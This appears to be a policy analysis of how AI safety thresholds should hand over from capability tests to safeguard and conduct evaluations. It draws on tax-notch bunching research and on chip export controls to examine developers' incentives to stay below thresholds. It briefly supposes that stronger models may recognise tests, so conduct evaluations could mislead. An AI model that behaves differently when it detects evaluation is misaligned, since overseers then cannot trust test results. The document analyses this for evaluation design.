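*Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studied notches in the Pakistani income tax. An earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), used the records of everyone who filed a personal return from 2006 to 2008. The incomes that self-employed people reported bunched sharply below every notch, with unusually few just above. Wage earners' reported incomes showed the same pattern less strongly.

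The bunching was large even though people weren't very sensitive to tax. The researchers estimated that, for the self-employed, keeping 1% more of each extra rupee would raise reported earnings by only 0.1% to 0.3%. A notch can therefore change the behaviour of people who would barely react to an ordinary tax rise. Most people in the range just above a notch still failed to respond, including about 90% of the wage earners there. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people not understanding the rules or not paying attention, and experienced filers made the mistake less often. Large AI companies have lawyers and only a few models to think about, so they should make it even less often.

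Some Pakistani taxpayers also changed their tax category instead of their income. People who earned less than half of their income from self-employment paid the lower rates for wage earners, and unusually many reported a share just under half. Kleven (2016), a review of bunching research, notes that economists have begun to apply the same methods to regulation, education and welfare programmes.

For an AI developer, the notch is the cost of the safeguards, tests and delay that begin at the threshold. If these cost $20 million, a developer is better off staying below the threshold unless the extra capability earns more than that. That amount is trivial for the largest companies, though a delay may not be. The expense matters more to small companies. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, describes a conversation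 about a startup whose whole team of 30 might have had to stop other work to meet the security requirements.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold without giving up much capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that other researchers had identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using more computation when the model answers. None of the compute rules the paper reviews places an obligation on the last method.

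There seems to be no publicly documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model just below a safety threshold, but that isn't strong evidence that it doesn't happen. Kleven and Waseem could see bunching because they had a whole country's tax returns, whereas a few dozen large models are too few to show an unusual cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the training compute developers report.

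Some evidence suggests that developers don't think the EU's threshold is worth avoiding. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes acted as if a model had crossed one of their own capability thresholds before they were sure it had. But a company that writes its own threshold can avoid it without holding a model back, by reinterpreting the wording, as Anthropic did when it judged that its upper weapons threshold was too broad if read literally.

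Bunching has happened in AI hardware. In 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and one criterion was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with rates below that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this was legal and that the US government believed such chips could be nearly as capable for training AI.

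The government rewrote the rules in October 2023. It dropped data transfer rate as a criterion, kept a limit on a chip's total performance, and added one on performance per unit of area. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) points out that the new limit was 5.92, just under the A100's 6.04. The government also created an intermediate class for chips slightly below the main thresholds, which could need an expedited licence.

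The chip case shows that companies will design a product around a threshold when its specifications are easy to adjust and a lot of money is at stake. Nvidia had expected $400 million in sales to China in a single quarter. A safety threshold usually makes a model more expensive to release but doesn't close off a whole market, so developers have less incentive to design around it. That incentive would be much stronger if a rule stopped them from releasing or training a model at all.

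### When the old method runs out first

Evaluators can reach a threshold before the method they are supposed to switch to exists. Painter warned in February 2025 that companies were still relying on inability arguments, and that these were becoming harder to make for almost every threat. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that would take an expert a full working day, and models already did about as well on them as experts did in the first two hours. Painter wanted companies to prepare for safety cases based on control, monitoring and alignment instead, which he expected to take a lot of work.

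Painter's example also shows how quickly a capability test can stop being useful. If the hardest tasks in a test take 12 hours and the best model can handle three-hour tasks, the model will reach the test's limit after two doublings, or eight months at one doubling every four months. If a reliable method for testing safeguards or conduct takes a year from now to develop, evaluators will go four months without an adequate test of capability, safeguards or conduct.

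Building a harder version of the old test may not fill the gap. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. At the same rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.4 in that time, so a test twice as hard as current models could manage would be out of date before it was finished.

Even if the new method is ready, its results are not in the same unit as the old ones, so evaluators may be unable to tell whether a change in results is a change in risk. If they use each method on only one side of the threshold, they will never find out whether the two methods agree at the threshold, as the column formulas do where they meet.

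### How three designs deal with these problems

In a hard switch, evaluators use one method below the threshold and another above it. In an overlap, they use both methods across a band of capability. In a third design, they don't change methods and instead make a single estimate of risk for each model.

| Problem | Hard switch | Overlap | One risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms at once | Misses up to half the risk | Covers both within the band | Covers every mechanism that the estimate includes |
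| Noisy scores | A few points can change the method | A few points can add or remove a method | Errors in other inputs matter more |
| Improvement between tests | Needs an early alarm | The band can serve as the alarm | Needs a forecast of capability |
| Incentive to stay below | Strong if crossing is expensive | Weaker if duties increase gradually | Becomes an incentive to report a low estimate |
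| Old method runs out | Leaves a gap if the new method isn't ready | Reveals the gap earlier | Still needs both methods for its inputs |
| Results not comparable | Not solved | Allows direct comparison within the band | Solved in principle by a common unit |
| Cost | Lowest | Two sets of tests within the band | Highest, mainly for data and expert estimates |

### The case for a hard switch

The main argument for a hard switch is that everyone can understand it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a value. Developers can plan for such a rule, and outsiders can see whether they followed it. A company that must weigh several kinds of evidence has more room to find reasons for releasing a model it already wants to release.

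People who disagree about the future can also agree on a fixed rule. Painter argues that someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far away has no reason to object to a rule that applies only when they arrive. If that person is right, the rule requires nothing beyond testing. He has also seen such rules lead companies to hire more safety and security staff, because managers could see that missing protections might one day delay a release.

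*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxy until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI risks well. The paper accepts that a rule restricting how companies can deploy models would need more careful analysis than a process rule, such as a duty to register a model, because an unnecessary registration does little harm. The research on notches also supports this distinction, because a duty that costs little to meet creates a small notch, which a developer gains little by avoiding.

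*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time.

That recommendation requires the threshold to move. If Kumar and Manning are right, the EU's current threshold will cover at least five times as many models by the end of 2028 as Erben and colleagues recommend. They call for regular reviews and admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. A rule that changes often is harder to plan for, so a hard switch loses some of its simplicity when it is updated to stay accurate.

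The choice of where to put the threshold is also a compromise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three options for a compute threshold. A threshold above the best current models applies only to capabilities that are hard to predict. One at their level may come too late, because those models may already be dangerous. One below them is the most cautious but may burden harmless models. Adding a safety margin lowers the threshold and makes a dangerous mistake less likely, but two nearly identical models on either side of it can still get different tests.

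A hard switch is therefore easiest to defend where mistakes have minor consequences, such as in choosing which models a government should look at. It is much harder to defend for deciding which evidence of safety to accept, because a model just below the threshold is never given the test most likely to reveal its danger.

### Running both methods across a band

In an overlap, evaluators start the new method before they stop relying on the old one. On the 100-task test, for example, they could rely on the capability evaluation alone below 40%. From 40% to 60%, they would also test safeguards and conduct. Above 60%, a developer could no longer cite the capability score as evidence that the model is safe, but evaluators would still measure capability to find out how much damage a failure could do.

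The design also needs a rule for dropping the new method. A later version of a model may score lower, either because it is weaker or by chance. If evaluators added the method above 40% and dropped it below 40%, a model with a true rate of 40% would switch back and forth at random, because each test would have about an even chance of landing on either side. Evaluators can prevent this by dropping the method only when the score falls below 30%. The same model would then have less than a 2% chance of scoring that low on each test. Engineers call this kind of gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

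The band protects well against noisy scores. A model with a true rate of 50% would score below 40% less than 2% of the time, so evaluators would nearly always test its safeguards and conduct. Under a hard switch at 50%, evaluators would skip those tests 46% of the time. The band also covers both mechanisms where their risks are closest to equal, as long as evaluators add the two risks instead of reporting only the larger one.

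The band is useful as a warning only if models are tested while they are inside it. If time horizons double every four months, a band from 2.8 to 8 hours lasts only six months, so a company that tested every six months would see about one model there, which isn't enough to learn how two methods compare. Testing every two months would give about three. The company could also keep its six-month schedule and start the band at 21 minutes, but the band would then include many harmless models.

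An overlap can weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold, but only if the duties grow gradually. An overlap with a large new duty at each edge creates that incentive at two scores instead of one. Suppose evaluators require 20 hours of red-team work for every percentage point a model scores above 40%. A model at 41% then needs 20 hours and one at 60% needs 400, so lowering the score by a point saves a developer only 20 hours.

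Evidence from Pakistan supports the gradual version. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule with kinks instead of notches. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared, and any new bunching at the kinks was not statistically significant. But some protections can't be gradual. A company either secures the model's weights against a foreign intelligence service or it doesn't, so a notch may remain even if the tests are phased in.

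Running both methods at once is the only way to compare them on the same models. Evaluators could rank the models in the band by capability, by how hard it is to get past their safeguards, and by how often they misbehave. If a model looks safe by one method and dangerous by the other, evaluators can investigate while the potential harm is still limited. They may also find that the new method doesn't work, which gives them some time to improve it before they have to depend on it. None of this is possible until someone has developed a new method to run alongside the old one.

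The comparison also holds only for models in the band. Two methods that agree about moderately capable models may still disagree about much stronger ones, which may be better at recognising tests. A propensity evaluation that is accurate at 45% could become misleading at 90%.

Cost is the strongest objection. A company has to run two sets of tests on every model in the band, and the new set includes red teams, simulated workplaces and long records to review. A company that already relies on safeguards pays for much of this anyway. The 30-person startup in Painter's example might not be able to afford it, and the rule would affect the startup earlier than a hard switch would.

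Two methods can also disagree, so the rule has to specify what to do then. The cautious choice is to act if either method finds a problem. Suppose each method wrongly flags 10% of safe models and misses 10% of dangerous ones, and the errors are independent. Acting on either result would then wrongly flag 19% of safe models but miss only 1% of dangerous ones. Acting only when both methods find a problem would wrongly flag 1% of safe models but miss 19% of dangerous ones. A company that could choose between these rules after seeing the results could avoid acting whenever the methods disagreed, without cheating on the tests.

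### One risk estimate at every level

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries already use such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

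Under this design, a developer would estimate each model's total risk and compare it with the limit. The estimate would include error, misuse and unauthorised action at every level of capability, so the rule could stay the same even if the largest source of risk changed. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which combine a model's capabilities, routes to harm and protections in one judgement, are a step towards this design.

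Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability threshold can apply to an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also see practical advantages in risk thresholds. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Measuring different hazards in the same unit lets a company spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. And because a risk threshold doesn't specify which protections to use, a company can adopt better ones as they appear.

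This design also makes small errors in a test score matter less. If estimated harm is proportional to a model's success rate, scoring 50% instead of 45% raises the estimate by 11% but doesn't change the evaluation method. But the limit on estimated harm is still a threshold, and a model whose estimate is close to it can end up on the wrong side.

Errors in the other inputs are far larger than 11%. Anterola and colleagues' model divides a biological attack into six stages and multiplies the chances of success at each. If experts overestimate the chance of success at every stage by 50%, the final estimate will be 11 times too high. If their errors are that large but independent, some will cancel out, and the final estimate will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7.

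Even the harm that has already happened is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound because most losses go unreported. If they had used the FBI figure and scaled everything else in proportion, the estimated yearly harm from releasing Mythos Preview to the public would be about $2.3 billion instead of $67.9 billion. Hacking is the hazard with the best data, so estimates for the others would be even less certain.

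Koessler and colleagues regard this unreliability as the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack. A lack of disasters is not very informative either. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would still be compatible with a constant risk of up to 26% a year.

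An estimate is also easier to influence than a count of computing operations. Anterola and colleagues' figure for ransomware against large companies is $12 billion if they use Mythos Preview's 60% success rate in a simulation. It would be $1.7 billion if they used the 8.4% that comes from multiplying their own estimates for each stage. A company near its limit could choose the lower figure without saying anything false. Koessler and colleagues recognise this incentive and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack so that no assessor can easily steer the total.

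Society would also have to decide how much risk to accept. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major AI regulation has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Other industries don't provide an agreed answer to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that found these limits:

| Rule | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Transport of dangerous substances, United Kingdom | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
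| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case used a limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That risk would be acceptable under the British standard but a hundred times too high under the Swiss one.

Both rules have a middle range. In many industries, an operator in that range must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This gives a risk threshold some of the advantages of an overlap, because a small error near one limit doesn't turn an acceptable risk into a forbidden one. Critics find the standard vague, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about which costs are excessive.

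Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds rather than make decisions from risk estimates alone. In the hacking example, a company would work out which success rate corresponds to the most harm it is willing to allow, and start requiring stronger protections at that rate. Risk estimates could play a more direct part if they became more reliable.

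That advice is from 2024 but still looks sound. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues had better data on hacking, but they still describe their inputs as illustrative and say that the calculation shouldn't determine whether a company releases a model. A rough estimate can still show that a threshold is in the wrong place. If the estimated harm from a model just below the threshold is 50 times the agreed limit, the harm would still exceed the limit even if the estimate were ten times too high.
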